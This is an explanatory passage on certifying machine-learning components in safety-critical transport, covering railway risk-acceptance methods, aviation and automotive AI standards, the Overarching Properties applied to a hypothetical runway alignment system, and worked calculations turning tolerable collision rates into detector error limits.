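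The company may apply a code of practice that is relevant to the hazard and either widely recognised in the railway industry or justified to the assessment body. If the company complies with the code, the regulation treats the risk from that hazard as acceptable without further analysis. This argument still infers safety from conformity, but two of its premises are written into law and it applies to one hazard at a time. Complying with a signalling code can therefore show that the risk from the hazard it covers is acceptable, but the company must argue separately about the others.

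A company can also compare the system with a reference system that has proved acceptably safe in use and would still qualify for approval. The reference system must have similar functions and interfaces and operate under similar operational and environmental conditions. Where the new system differs, the company must show that it is at least as safe.

The company can also estimate the risk explicitly, in numbers or by reasoned judgement, and must do so when the other methods do not cover a hazard. A 2015 amendment added numerical targets for failures of technical systems. The strictest target allows at most one failure per billion operating hours when a failure could lead directly to a catastrophic accident.

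A company might introduce a driverless train that uses a trained network to spot obstacles on the track. The company could still use codes of practice for the wiring and the brakes. For the detector, it would struggle to find a code with as long a record as signalling codes have. It could propose one from another industry, but it would have to persuade the assessment body that the code is relevant to missed obstacles.

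A human driver is hard to use as a reference because railways seldom know how often drivers miss obstacles they could have seen, and because a neural network may fail in situations that drivers find easy. A similar detector on another line would be a better reference once it had a record of safe use. But a line with more fog or different trackside vegetation might not count as similar, and retraining the network would mean making the comparison again.

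That leaves explicit estimation for most novel learned functions. Suppose that an obstacle blocks the train's path once in 10,000 operating hours and that the detector misses one obstacle in a hundred. If nothing else stops the train, it will hit an obstacle about once in a million hours. The company has to show that the miss rate holds for the obstacles the train will meet, not just for those in the test images. It also has to justify accepting that collision rate.

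### How newer documents divide the work

Several newer documents deal directly with learned or automated systems, but not all of them were ready for use in late 2026. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, in December 2024. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO reviews after three years. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles and other products that work without human supervision, reached its third edition in March 2023. Companies can use both now, but neither is compulsory in itself.

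In aviation, the joint committee's standard is called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. The committee had aimed to publish it in June 2026, after a first ballot that produced about 1,800 comments. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued its proposal on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. In a September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) still described the NPA as a proposal. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal was due in 2026 and would apply the framework to the rules for each part of aviation.

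The United Nations forum for vehicle rules approved two parallel texts on automated driving in June 2026, Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported that they were expected to enter into force in about a month. But a treaty notice (United Nations, 2026) shows that the UN received the draft of Regulation No. 185 on 28 July and that governments have six months from then to respond, so it cannot count as adopted before late January 2027. The global technical regulation depends on national law. Canada, for example, must implement it through its own regulations, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Bennett Jones, 2026).

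The table compares what each document requires a company to show. The aviation entries are based on the committee's seventh draft and EASA's description of its framework, either of which could change before the final text.

| Document | About the hazard | About the process |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | The AI component meets safety requirements that come from the vehicle's hazard analysis, and an argument explains why | The company controlled data, training, testing and later changes over a defined life cycle |
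| UL 4600 | The company has identified the hazards and argued from evidence that the product is acceptably safe | The safety case covers the required topics, has had independent assessment and stays up to date |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | A hazard assessment has placed the component at level C or below | The developers met objectives for data, training and implementation, with more rigour at higher levels |
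| EASA's framework | The company knows what risk the AI adds, and its evidence connects to the aviation safety assessment | The company selected and labelled the data properly, verified the model and will monitor it in use |
| UN rules on automated driving | The system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human | The maker has an audited safety management system, uses credible tests and reports on performance in service |

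ARP6983 / ED-324 is the closest to DO-178C. It sets objectives for data and performance in place of the expectation that engineers can trace a model's inner design. Like DO-178C, it relies on the aircraft's existing safety process to deal with hazards. The first edition covers only models that are trained on labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Developers cannot use it for components at level A or B, which rules out any model whose failure could by itself bring down an aircraft. A second edition is due to cover other techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions.

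EASA acknowledges that conventional requirements may not fully describe how a learned system behaves. It recommends that regulators first find out what the system is for, what it should not do and how the evidence relates to the safety assessment. The amount of evidence should match the risk and how heavily people rely on the system. For example, a tool may not need formal qualification if somebody else checks its output fully and independently.

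For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 supplements older standards, under which carmakers analyse the hazards of the whole vehicle. A team applying it to a detector like SMIRK's would start from safety requirements such as the limit on missed pedestrians. It would then have to argue that its data, training and tests give good grounds to believe the detector meets them. The result depends on the quality of that argument and on the vehicle-level analysis that produced the limit.

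Under UL 4600, the safety case itself must conform to the standard. UL 4600 lists topics that the safety case must deal with, along with many pitfalls that its writers might overlook, but it sets no pass mark for driving performance and no fixed set of road tests. The list gives some protection against the selective arguments that Leveson criticises, because a company cannot silently leave out a required topic. The assessor must still judge whether the argument about a particular hazard is any good.

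The UN rules combine a safety case with an audit of the company and continued reporting after sale. According to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The rules apply to systems that do the whole driving task, so they do not cover an emergency brake like SMIRK. Like the first edition of the aviation standard, they also exclude systems that keep modifying themselves in service, so the evidence concerns a version that stays fixed until the maker changes it.

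The UN comparison with a competent and careful human driver resembles the use of a reference system on railways, but it concerns driving as a whole. An automated car could cause fewer crashes than people do because it never gets tired, and still be worse at noticing children at dusk. A claim about children at dusk therefore needs its own argument in the safety case. Alongside its performance tests, the European Union's existing regulation on automated driving provides for this more specific check by setting criteria for judging whether the maker's safety concept addresses the relevant traffic scenarios, hazards and risks.

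## Intent, correctness and innocuity, worked through on a runway alignment system

Neither DO-178C nor the first edition of ARP6983 / ED-324 offers a good route to approval for a trained network whose failure could by itself bring down an aircraft. The three Overarching Properties (intent, correctness and innocuity) may offer one. People from the FAA, NASA and industry have been developing them since 2015, with the idea that a regulator can approve a product for use on an aircraft if it has all three. In July 2026 the FAA published a report in which GE researchers apply the properties to a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway after touchdown.

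### What the three properties require

Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, sets them out in the working group's words:

- Intent means that "the defined intended behavior is correct and complete with respect to the desired behavior."
- Correctness means that "the implementation is correct with respect to its defined intended behavior" when it operates under "foreseeable operating conditions."
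- Innocuity means that "any part of the implementation that is not required by the defined intended behavior" (in other words, anything extra) "has no unacceptable impact."

The group chose these unusual phrases over common words such as "requirements" and "validation" because people tend to skip the written definition of a word they think they know. The desired behaviour consists of the needs and constraints that the stakeholders express, including those from regulations and the safety assessment. The defined intended behaviour is the record of these, usually a set of requirements. The implementation is the hardware or software that the company wants approved. Foreseeable operating conditions are the conditions inside and outside the system during use, including all known abnormal ones. An unacceptable impact is one that compromises the safety assessment.

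The Airbus that ran off the runway at Warsaw arguably had correctness without intent, because its written requirements did not capture the need to slow down promptly after an uneven touchdown. Innocuity covers extras, such as functions in a reused component that the new product does not need, or requirements that programmers add during development. The group allows these if they do no harm.

In the safety assessment, engineers identify failure conditions (roughly, failures or errors that affect the aircraft or the people in it), classify how serious they are, and add whatever behaviour the product needs to control them. A company must have a record of this work before it can show that a product has the properties of intent, correctness and innocuity, but the properties do not cover how the engineers carry out the assessment.

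Nobody has proved that the three properties are sufficient. Since 2016 their supporters have challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three and still has a flaw that ought to prevent approval, and by 2019 nobody had. Holloway treats this as suggestive and adds that nobody has proved current methods sufficient either, although those have a long record in service. The challenge is hard to win because the group assumes that the stakeholders know enough to express what they need. An applicant has to state this assumption but not justify it. If everyone involved overlooks a hazard, the requirements can match what the stakeholders asked for, the product can match the requirements, and anything extra in the product can be consistent with the safety assessment. The assumption excludes this case from the challenge, even though the product would be unsafe.

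The group intends the properties as an additional route. A company that prefers DO-178C could keep using it, and could even propose it as its process for achieving the properties.

### Five misreadings

Intent, correctness and innocuity restate what most safety standards already aim for, which is that engineers specify a product properly and that the product does what they specified and nothing it should not do. The belief that these properties introduce new concepts is one of five common misunderstandings that Daw, an aviation researcher at the University of Stuttgart, and Holloway, of NASA, correct in *From Skepticism to Understanding* (2025).

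Another supposed misreading is that the properties are too abstract to be practical. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) makes a version of this criticism, saying that the properties are too abstract to be a complete and usable means of compliance until somebody refines them. Daw and Holloway reply that the abstraction is deliberate, because it lets the properties cover technologies that existing standards do not, and they list 14 case studies, five of which involve learned components. For example, *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification* (2025) applies the properties to three published aviation applications. It found that the three arguments shared some features but differed in strategy because of the particular technology and its use.

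The case studies show that engineers can organise an argument around the properties. They give less support to Daw and Holloway's conclusion that real projects are using the properties successfully, since the paper mentions no product that gained approval this way. In one case, Paul, Prince and colleagues had designed a backup power supply for a flight data recorder, with neural networks that monitor its battery (*Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems*, 2023). According to Daw and Holloway, later work on the battery monitor established innocuity, but doubts about how well the data represented real use prevented a full demonstration of intent and correctness. They reasonably count this as a success for the properties because it exposed a gap, though exposing a gap does not show engineers how to close it.

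The properties also apply outside aviation, though some people think otherwise. Only a few parts of the official text are specific to aviation: the definition of a failure condition, two references to aviation's assurance levels, and a clause about keeping aircraft airworthy. Daw and Holloway find the same three concerns in car and railway standards.

With the Overarching Properties, a company must propose its own objectives and argue that they are the right ones, as well as negotiate with the regulator over how it will meet them. It is therefore also a mistake to expect the properties to work like a checklist. Under DO-178C, the standard fixes the objectives, and the company negotiates only how it will meet them. The working group tried to write general criteria for assessors in 2017 and 2018, but trials showed deficiencies in them, and the group turned to explicit arguments instead.

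Finally, people confuse the properties with technical qualities such as robustness, which means that small disturbances in the input do not greatly change the output. Robustness involves all three properties. The amount of robustness the product needs is part of the requirements, so it falls under intent. The tests that measure it fall under correctness. Since nobody can test every possible input, the company must also argue that the aircraft stays safe when an input falls outside the tested range, and Daw and Holloway place that argument under innocuity.

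### How the properties fit a hazard claim

Correctness corresponds closely to the part of a hazard claim about whether the built system has the chosen feature and whether the feature works. Intent covers some of the part about choosing the feature, because the record of what the product should do must include it. The rest of that choice happens in the safety assessment, along with identifying the hazard and explaining how it leads to harm. A company could therefore show all three properties while the first two parts of its hazard claim still depend on an assessment that those properties do not cover.

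The requirement that a feature add no unacceptable new hazard overlaps only partly with innocuity, which applies to whatever the requirements do not call for. The rule calls for the derail at a diamond crossing, and the derail creates a risk by working as intended. Innocuity would not cover a similar required device on an aircraft, so the safety assessment would have to identify the new risk, and the requirements would have to limit it. Ghost braking by SMIRK would also fall outside innocuity on a strict reading, because an unnecessary stop violates SMIRK's top-level requirement and is therefore a failure of correctness.

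The scope also differs, since the properties concern a whole product, whereas a hazard claim concerns one hazard. If a product lacks intent because its requirements omit something irrelevant to the hazard, such as a data recorder, the hazard claim can still be true. Someone making a hazard claim can also limit it to dry weather, even if the vehicle operates in rain. To show correctness, a company would have to show that the system works in rain or keep it out of the rain, because foreseeable operating conditions include all the known conditions in which the system is used.

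### The runway alignment system

The GE report is Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*. The FAA sponsored this research, but the report carries a notice that it is not FAA policy. The team had already developed arguments for the battery monitor, whose failure would have only minor consequences, and wanted a harder case. It scored four candidates against weighted criteria. It gave the highest weight to five criteria, including how easily it could publish the work and how complex the AI was, and zero weight to the maturity of existing verification evidence. This weighting is defensible in a project that aims to improve a form of argument, but it made the example unlikely to supply much evidence.

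The imagined system would help an aircraft land when its pilots are incapacitated or need more assistance. After touchdown, it would keep the nose pointing along the runway's centre line until the aircraft stops. The team considered one version that a person can override and another with no human supervision. It judged that a failure could be catastrophic in either version and assumed the highest assurance level, A.

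Three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, take pictures of the runway. Each camera unit simplifies its pictures and passes them to its own runway perception subsystem. There, an input filter rejects pictures unlike those in the training data, and a neural network processes the rest. The network outputs the aircraft's sideways distance from the centre line and the angle between the aircraft's long axis and that line. The flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft, uses the outputs from all three subsystems to decide on a steering correction and sends commands to the autopilot.

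The team used a public network and public data from Stanford University. The pictures come from a flight simulator and show one runway, at Grant County International Airport, from a camera on the right wing of a simulated Cessna 208B. Each picture is reduced to an 8 by 16 grid of grey values before it reaches the network. The network's creators kept it small so that they could analyse it with a mathematical verification tool. It has layers of 128, 16, 8 and 8 neurons before the two outputs.

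They trained one version on each of four lighting conditions and a fifth on 179,327 pictures covering all four. The table shows each version's error on test pictures, rounded to one decimal place. This error is based on the squared errors in the two outputs, so lower is better and large mistakes count heavily.

| Trained on | Afternoon | Morning | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
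| Morning | 4.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Overcast | 3.9 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 71.1 | 69.6 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The networks trained on a single daytime condition do very badly at night. The combined network, which the team chose for its study, does better at night than the network trained only on night pictures, but its error at night is still four to six times its error in the other conditions.

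It is hard to tell what these figures mean for an aircraft because they combine errors in position and angle. If the measure is the sum of the two squared errors, in metres and degrees, the night-time figure of 15.7 could mean a typical error of about four metres to one side with no error in angle, or about four degrees with no error in position. The average also does not show whether the network is slightly wrong in most pictures or very wrong in a few. A safety argument would need separate limits for position and angle, and neither the table nor the requirements contain any.

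### Failure conditions and requirements

The team carried out a functional hazard assessment. In this standard aviation exercise, engineers consider what would happen if the aircraft lost each function or if the function gave wrong results. They identified six failure conditions at three levels and rated them all catastrophic:

- The whole system can lose lateral steering or steer incorrectly.
- The perception subsystems can all stop supplying correction data, or together supply dangerously misleading data.
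- A network can give a wrong answer because of common disturbances missing from its training data, such as noise or a tilted picture. The team calls this a robustness failure. A network can also give no answer, because its filter has blocked a picture unlike the training data, for example after a change of sensor.

Paul and colleagues say that these examples are not exhaustive. They then write a requirement at each of four levels.

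| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| System | The perception subsystem computes the angle between the aircraft's centre line and the runway's during approach and landing |
| High-level software | The network computes this angle when it receives a filtered picture |
| Low-level software | The training data include altered pictures that cover every known, non-malicious variation in the input that could affect the output under the foreseeable operating conditions |
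| Flight management system | The computer announces that it cannot determine the lateral position if all three sets of correction data disagree for ten cycles in a row |

The first two requirements show how intent can fail. The flight management system needs both the aircraft's position and its angle, but these requirements mention only the angle. An aircraft can point along the runway and still be rolling along its edge, so a network that never computed the position would meet both requirements. The requirements also apply during the approach, but all the pictures show an aircraft moving along the runway. And because they set no maximum error, a tester would have no threshold for passing or failing the network.

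These gaps matter less in a worked example than they would in an application for approval. But they suggest that defining intent clearly does not by itself help engineers notice what they have left out. Someone still has to compare the requirements with what the aircraft needs.

### From a tilted picture to a premise

As an example of the robustness failure, suppose that a camera's mounting shifts slightly, tilting its pictures, and that the training data contained no tilted pictures. If the filter does not reject them, the network may report that an aircraft on the centre line is to the left of it. If this error dominates the combined data, the perception subsystems supply dangerously misleading information. The flight management system then steers to the right, and the aircraft may leave the runway.

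The team wrote the low-level requirement about training data specifically to address this failure condition. To meet this requirement, the developers would also train the network on altered copies of their pictures, some of them tilted. Because of the tracing problem with neural networks, the team could not derive the requirement from a higher-level one in the usual way, so it worked backwards from the ways the network could cause harm.

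This requirement concerns the training data, not how the finished network behaves. A network could train on thousands of tilted pictures and still handle some of them badly. The requirement also covers only known variations. Paul and colleagues call it notional and leave an analysis of its quality outside the report. They describe pictures under different lighting but no tilted or noisy copies, so even this requirement is an illustration that they did not show the network to meet.

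The requirement then supports a premise in the argument for innocuity. Here the team had to depart from the property's plain wording, which asks about parts that the requirements do not call for. An engineer can find an unused function in ordinary code, but cannot point to the neurons that nobody asked for. The team therefore broadened the question to cover anything the network or its filter might do that could contribute to harm. Its argument for innocuity runs roughly as follows:

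1. The safety assessment of the component identifies all its possible failure conditions.
2. Requirements on the component, or on the equipment that receives its outputs, mitigate every failure condition identified.
3. So no part of the component can have an unacceptable impact.

The tilted picture belongs to the second step, which the team labels premise C2. The assessment identified the robustness failure, and the requirement about training data is meant to mitigate it.

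C2 originally mentioned only requirements on the component. The runway system led the team to change it, because a network can also be wrong about an ordinary picture that it has not seen before. The team does not regard this as a malfunction, since no network is always right, but counts it as a failure condition if it could contribute to harm. Nothing about the picture would make the filter reject it, and the network has no other information to check its answer against. The team therefore added the two extra cameras and subsystems, and required the flight management system to announce a persistent disagreement.

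That requirement gives limited protection because it applies only when all three sets of data disagree. If two networks make the same mistake, their outputs agree and the computer announces nothing. Three networks trained on similar pictures could well make similar mistakes, for instance at night, when the measured errors are largest. The report also does not define a cycle or specify how large a difference counts as disagreement. At the data set's rate of one picture per second, ten cycles would take ten seconds, although a real system would presumably run faster.

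An announcement also has to lead to some action. A supervising pilot can take over the steering. In the version without a human, the flight management system would receive a warning that its data were unreliable but would have nothing else in the stated design to steer by. The aircraft would then lose steering instead of steering incorrectly, and the team rated both catastrophic. Paul and colleagues describe the three subsystems as a simple example and say other solutions exist. A complete design would need a further requirement for this case, perhaps an independent way to hold the aircraft straight while it brakes.

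The first step of the argument has a more general weakness, because the conclusion that no part of the component can do unacceptable harm follows only if the assessment has found every failure condition. The team acknowledges in a footnote that this is hard to prove for systems in real-world environments. It deliberately left its own list of failure conditions incomplete, so the argument for innocuity cannot yet succeed for the runway system, even if every requirement so far were met.

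### Evidence, assumptions and open questions

Each property has its own argument, and Paul and colleagues say that each premise needs separate verification and supporting evidence. They attach no evidence to the premises for the runway system. Some of their material could become evidence, but it falls well short of what the premises need.

The argument for intent needs requirements that are correct, complete and verifiable. It also needs development data that match the foreseeable operating conditions and contain no wrong or malicious samples. The team has a few sample requirements and simulated pictures of one runway as seen from the right wing. The nose and left-wing cameras have no data of their own. The team thinks that the customer, safety engineers, AI engineers, regulators and others should agree on the operating conditions in increasing detail, but there is no sign that anyone has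 done this for the imagined system.

To show correctness, the engineers must check the finished network, and then the version installed on the aircraft's computer, against qualification data. The team requires these data and the people who use them to be logically separate from development, so that qualification and development do not influence each other. The error figures in the table come from test pictures that the network's creators set aside from the same collection as the training pictures. Under the team's definitions, such testing is part of development, so the figures are useful for comparing networks but do not show that the chosen network is accurate enough for level A.

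The innocuity argument includes the example failure conditions and the requirements that address some of them. These illustrate what it would mean to satisfy C2, but they are not evidence that the premise holds, because nobody has shown that the requirements would reduce the danger enough.

Other parts of the argument rest on stated assumptions. The team assumes that other engineers will verify the simplification of the pictures, which matters because a picture processed differently in flight could invalidate the earlier tests. It also assumes that somebody will show separately that the flight management system meets its requirement. The team considers innocuity established if adequate requirements on that system exist. Current practice similarly has different groups assess different equipment, and the team expects existing standards to cover much of the conventional hardware and software.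 But if the flight management system did not meet its requirement, the argument could no longer rely on the main protection against the network's errors on ordinary pictures.

The company applying the method must also plan how to provide evidence. It would have to adapt the general premises to its own system, break them into smaller claims and decide how rigorous each check must be. The white paper's complaint about abstraction is therefore still partly justified. The team has made progress by refining the three properties into premises about data, training and requirements, but the premises do not specify how much data is enough or how small an error has to be.

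Paul and colleagues consider the results promising but say they cannot rigorously validate the arguments until several hard questions are answered. They want to know how to define an abnormal picture well enough to design the filter, and how to test efficiently whether data represent a complex environment. They also ask how to detect a network's failures during operation, and whether the arguments could include some explanation of how the network works. Finally, they need a way to estimate how often a network fails, as engineers already do for conventional sensors, so that they can write suitable requirements for the rest of the aircraft. Without that estimate, the designers of the flight management system cannot tell whether three cameras are enough.

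## From a hazard to a requirement on a learned component

The requirements for the runway system set no limit on the network's error. To set one, engineers decide how often the vehicle may enter the hazardous state, find out how the learned component could put it there, and calculate from these how often the component may go wrong. The arithmetic is simple, but it depends on assumptions about traffic, weather and the rest of the vehicle that are harder to defend.

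### How a learned component contributes to a hazard

A network can cause danger even when its output is right, and it can be wrong without causing danger, for example if it places a pedestrian a few centimetres from their true position. *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) therefore distinguishes accuracy, failure and safety. An output is accurate if it is close enough to the truth or to the best available action, a failure if its error exceeds what the requirements allow, and unsafe if it crosses a threshold beyond which the vehicle can enter a hazardous state.

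A hazard contribution mode is a way a component's output can lead to a hazardous state. Smith and colleagues distinguish four modes by whether the output is accurate and whether the developers saw such performance when they validated the model.

| | Accurate output | Output with error |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected performance** | A lane-keeping network correctly measures the distance to old lane markings that no longer apply, and the car leaves its lane | Sensor errors make the network place the lane boundary too far away, and the car drifts across it |
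| **Unexpected performance** | A drone meets another aircraft head-on and banks left, which its training rewarded, although the rules of the air require both to bank right | A network with good average results misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

The boundary between the two rows is blurred. The lane-keeping developers had left old markings out of the training data, so the car's behaviour could equally count as unexpected. Smith and colleagues accept that the causes overlap and do not claim that their list is complete. They separate the rows mainly because the remedies differ. Developers can do much to improve expected performance in advance, through better data and training objectives, but unexpected performance needs more monitoring in use and more protection elsewhere in the system.

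The columns matter more to someone writing requirements. A tighter limit on error would help with the misplaced lane boundary and the missed pedestrian, but not with the car that follows old markings, because in that case the network measured the distance correctly. That hazard needs a requirement that specifies which markings the network should use.

### Burton's causal model

Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, traces how a dangerous error arises. A pedestrian detector might go through the sequence like this:

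1. The training data contain too few pictures taken at night. This is the cause.
2. The trained model is therefore poor at separating dark clothes from a dark background. Burton calls such a weakness an insufficiency.
3. A pedestrian in a black coat steps into the road at night. This is the triggering condition, which exposes the insufficiency.
4. The model reports no pedestrian.
5. The checks on the model's output do not catch the error, and the car fails to brake.

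Engineers can set a requirement at each step, such as a minimum share of night-time pictures or a limit on missed pedestrians. For the checks, they can require a certain diagnostic coverage, which is the proportion of the model's dangerous errors that the checks catch. The achievable coverage depends on the type of error. A rule like SMIRK's can reject a detection of a pedestrian in mid-air, but when the model misses a pedestrian, there is nothing in the output to examine. Burton notes that there may be no effective check during operation for some missed detections, in which case engineers have to set stricter requirements for the model itself.

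A complete specification would give the correct output for every possible picture, which nobody can write. Burton uses a safety contract instead, which states what the system must guarantee whenever certain assumptions hold:

*For every input i: if A(i) is true, then G(i, M(i)) is true.*

Here A stands for the assumptions, M(i) for the system's output and G for the guarantees. For SMIRK, A might include clear daylight and a single upright pedestrian, and G might require the system to report that pedestrian's position to within a stated distance. Nobody can prove this for all inputs, and no real detector would satisfy it without exception. The practical version is therefore a probability:

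*P(G is true, given that A is true) ≥ AC*

AC is the acceptance criterion, the lowest tolerable probability that the system keeps its guarantees. The calculation weights each input by how often it occurs in operation, and Burton points out that nobody can fully know those frequencies on a public road. A simple count of failures weights every test picture equally. If half the test pictures show rain but it rains only a tenth of the time on the real road, the count gives rain five times its real weight.

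### AMLAS, and its first two stages

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a method from the University of York for building a learned component's safety case while the component is being developed. Borg and colleagues followed it for SMIRK. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe its six stages:

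1. Define the scope of the safety case and the component's share of the vehicle's safety requirements.
2. Turn that share into requirements that suit a learned model.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train candidate models and select one.
5. Verify the selected model on data that its developers have not used.
6. Install it in the vehicle, test it there and monitor it in use.

Each stage produces a part of the argument and its evidence, and a poor result can send the team back to an earlier stage.

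Stage one starts from safety requirements other engineers have derived from the vehicle's hazards. The team describes what the component does, the system around it and the environment, then decides which requirements apply to the component. At this point a requirement should not depend on the technology, so it would apply equally to a detector programmed by hand.

Paterson and colleagues use the example of a car that must obey stop signs. The team first decides how many signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. It then estimates how many signs the car will meet in that distance, which gives a tolerable probability of missing any one sign. Because the camera takes many images of each sign, the team also works out how many detections the car needs before it can respond. The car's top speed and its braking on a bad surface determine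 how far from the sign those detections must happen.

The result is three safety requirements:

- **SR1:** The detector finds stop signs on the car's path, in the right place, in 95 per cent of the images taken within 80 metres of one.
- **SR2:** The probability of reporting a stop sign where none exists is below 1 per cent in each image.
- **SR3:** The detector places each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, because a misplaced sign may seem to apply to the wrong road.

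Paterson and colleagues do not give the permissible number of missed signs, so a reader cannot check that 95 per cent follows from it.

In stage two, the team restates these requirements in terms that developers can measure on a model. AMLAS calls for at least one requirement on performance and one on robustness, which here means maintaining that performance as conditions such as rain vary. The team must then validate the new requirements. Experts can review them, or engineers can simulate a car whose detector exactly meets them and check whether the car behaves safely. The simulation can show that a requirement is too weak before anyone has trained a detector.

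The safety case needs an argument that the new requirements properly reflect the ones from stage one. AMLAS gives no formula for this argument, and Paterson and colleagues list the choice of precise metrics among the open questions.

### From a tolerable collision rate to a miss rate

The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe a real vehicle. Suppose a regulator tolerates 10⁻⁷ collisions an hour from missed pedestrians, or one in ten million hours. The car has 0.1 critical encounters an hour, meaning that once in ten hours it will hit somebody unless something makes it brake. If the learned detector misses the pedestrian, other protections, such as a radar and an attentive driver, fail to prevent the collision in 1 of 100 cases. The calculation is:

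*collisions per hour = encounters per hour × misses per encounter × failures of other protections per miss*

*10⁻⁷ = 0.1 × p × 0.01, so p = 10⁻⁴*

The detector may therefore miss at most one encounter in 10,000. Demonstrating such a low rate by testing is a separate problem.

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) published a similar calculation for automated cars in *MTBF Model for AVs*. They multiply the rate of perception errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where such an error would cause a collision. They do this separately for underestimated dangers and false alarms in each speed range, then add the results. Using data from German motorways, they calculated that the rate of perception errors would have to be below 10⁻⁵ for the car to average a million hours between collisions. This limit applies to errors over driving time, so it is not directly comparable with the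 10⁻⁴ above, which applies to misses per critical encounter.

Multiplying the terms gives the right collision rate only if each term is correct for the conditions in question. Suppose that in fog the detector still misses one encounter in 10,000, but the other protections fail in 1 of 10 misses because the driver cannot see the pedestrian either. The rate becomes 0.1 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁶ collisions an hour, which is ten times the limit, although the detector still meets its requirement. If fog also made the detector miss ten times as often, the rate would be a hundred times the limit.

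If 5 per cent of driving takes place in fog and fog does not affect the detector, the rate averaged over the year is 1.45 × 10⁻⁷, still well over the limit, and about a third of the collisions happen in fog. The team could require the detector to miss at most one encounter in 100,000 in fog, strengthen the other protections, or exclude fog from the operating conditions.

The figure for the other protections must therefore be the probability that they fail when the detector has missed. A test of the radar or the driver alone does not measure this. Oboril and colleagues make a similar assumption when they treat perception errors and dangerous situations as independent. But their model lets a team divide driving into separate profiles, and a profile for fog would reduce the error if the team had enough data for it.

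### From encounters to images

The limit of 10⁻⁴ applies per encounter, but developers usually measure a detector's performance per image. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) derives one kind of limit from the other for a system that alerts pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "No Entry" sign. The pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves, so a failed alert counts as minor in the safety assessment, which sets a limit of 10⁻³ failures per flight hour. Pai divides this limit among the parts of the system, allows for two signs on an average flight, and arrives at a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per taxi operation.

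The detector gets 12 images of a sign in the time available. The software confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least six of them, in any order, and misses it if the detector fails in seven or more. Let p be the probability of a miss in one image. If p is the same for every image and the misses are independent, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution:

*P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, added up for i = 7 to 12*

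C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The probability of missing a sign reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at p = 0.1, so the detector may miss one image in ten. On these assumptions, the system would miss about one sign in 20,000 (5 × 10⁻⁵), which is within the limit.

Pai then connects p to generalisation error, a measure that machine learning developers already use. If a wrong answer scores 1 and a right answer scores 0, the generalisation error is the average score over all the inputs the model will receive in operation. This average equals the probability of a wrong answer, so the generalisation error may be at most 0.124. Pai requires the model to miss no more than 10 per cent of the test images.

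A test uses only a sample, so its result can differ from the true error. Pai uses a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, to find the number of independent samples, n, that the team needs:

*n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)*

Here ε is the largest acceptable difference between the measured and true errors, and δ is the accepted probability of exceeding it. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to 0.001. These values give a sample size of 26,393, and the samples must represent real operation.

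The derivation assumes that the camera works, that the images arrive intact and in order, and that nothing else in the scene resembles the sign. It also leaves out false detections, which Pai says makes the requirements too optimistic.

Independence is the hardest assumption to accept, because successive images from a moving aircraft are very similar. Pai concedes that the detector's answers are not independent. Suppose glare makes the detector miss one sign in ten in all 12 of its images, while it finds the remaining signs in every image. The detector still misses the sign in only 10 per cent of images, but the system misses 10 per cent of signs, which is 500 times the limit.

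Pai replies that the binomial model is only for setting requirements, and that engineers must verify them on realistic sequences in which the images depend on each other. Such testing works for the limit per sign, because a detector with clustered misses would fail it. The same detector would meet the limit per image, so that limit is not sufficient. It is a useful target for developers, but the safety claim depends on the limit per sign.

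The same difficulty affects SR1 in the stop-sign example if testers pool their images. A detector that misses 5 per cent of the pooled images might miss one in 20 images of each sign, which should do no harm. It might instead miss every image of one sign in 20, and the car would then drive past that sign. Burton suggests that requirements can limit the number of successive errors, which would rule out a detector that fails in the second way.

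### What average accuracy hides

An average over encounters can also mislead. Suppose 100 of a car's 10,000 critical encounters involve pedestrians in dark clothes at night. Detector A misses 50 of these 100 and nobody else. Detector B misses 60 people, spread evenly over all 10,000 encounters. A has the higher average detection rate, at 99.5 per cent against 99.4.

Suppose the other protections fail in 1 of 10 misses when the pedestrian is wearing dark clothes at night, and in 1 of 100 misses otherwise. Detector A's misses then lead to about five collisions, and detector B's to fewer than one. A team that picked the detector with the higher average would get the more dangerous one. It could avoid this by setting a separate limit for pedestrians in dark clothes at night, but it would then need enough test data for that group alone.

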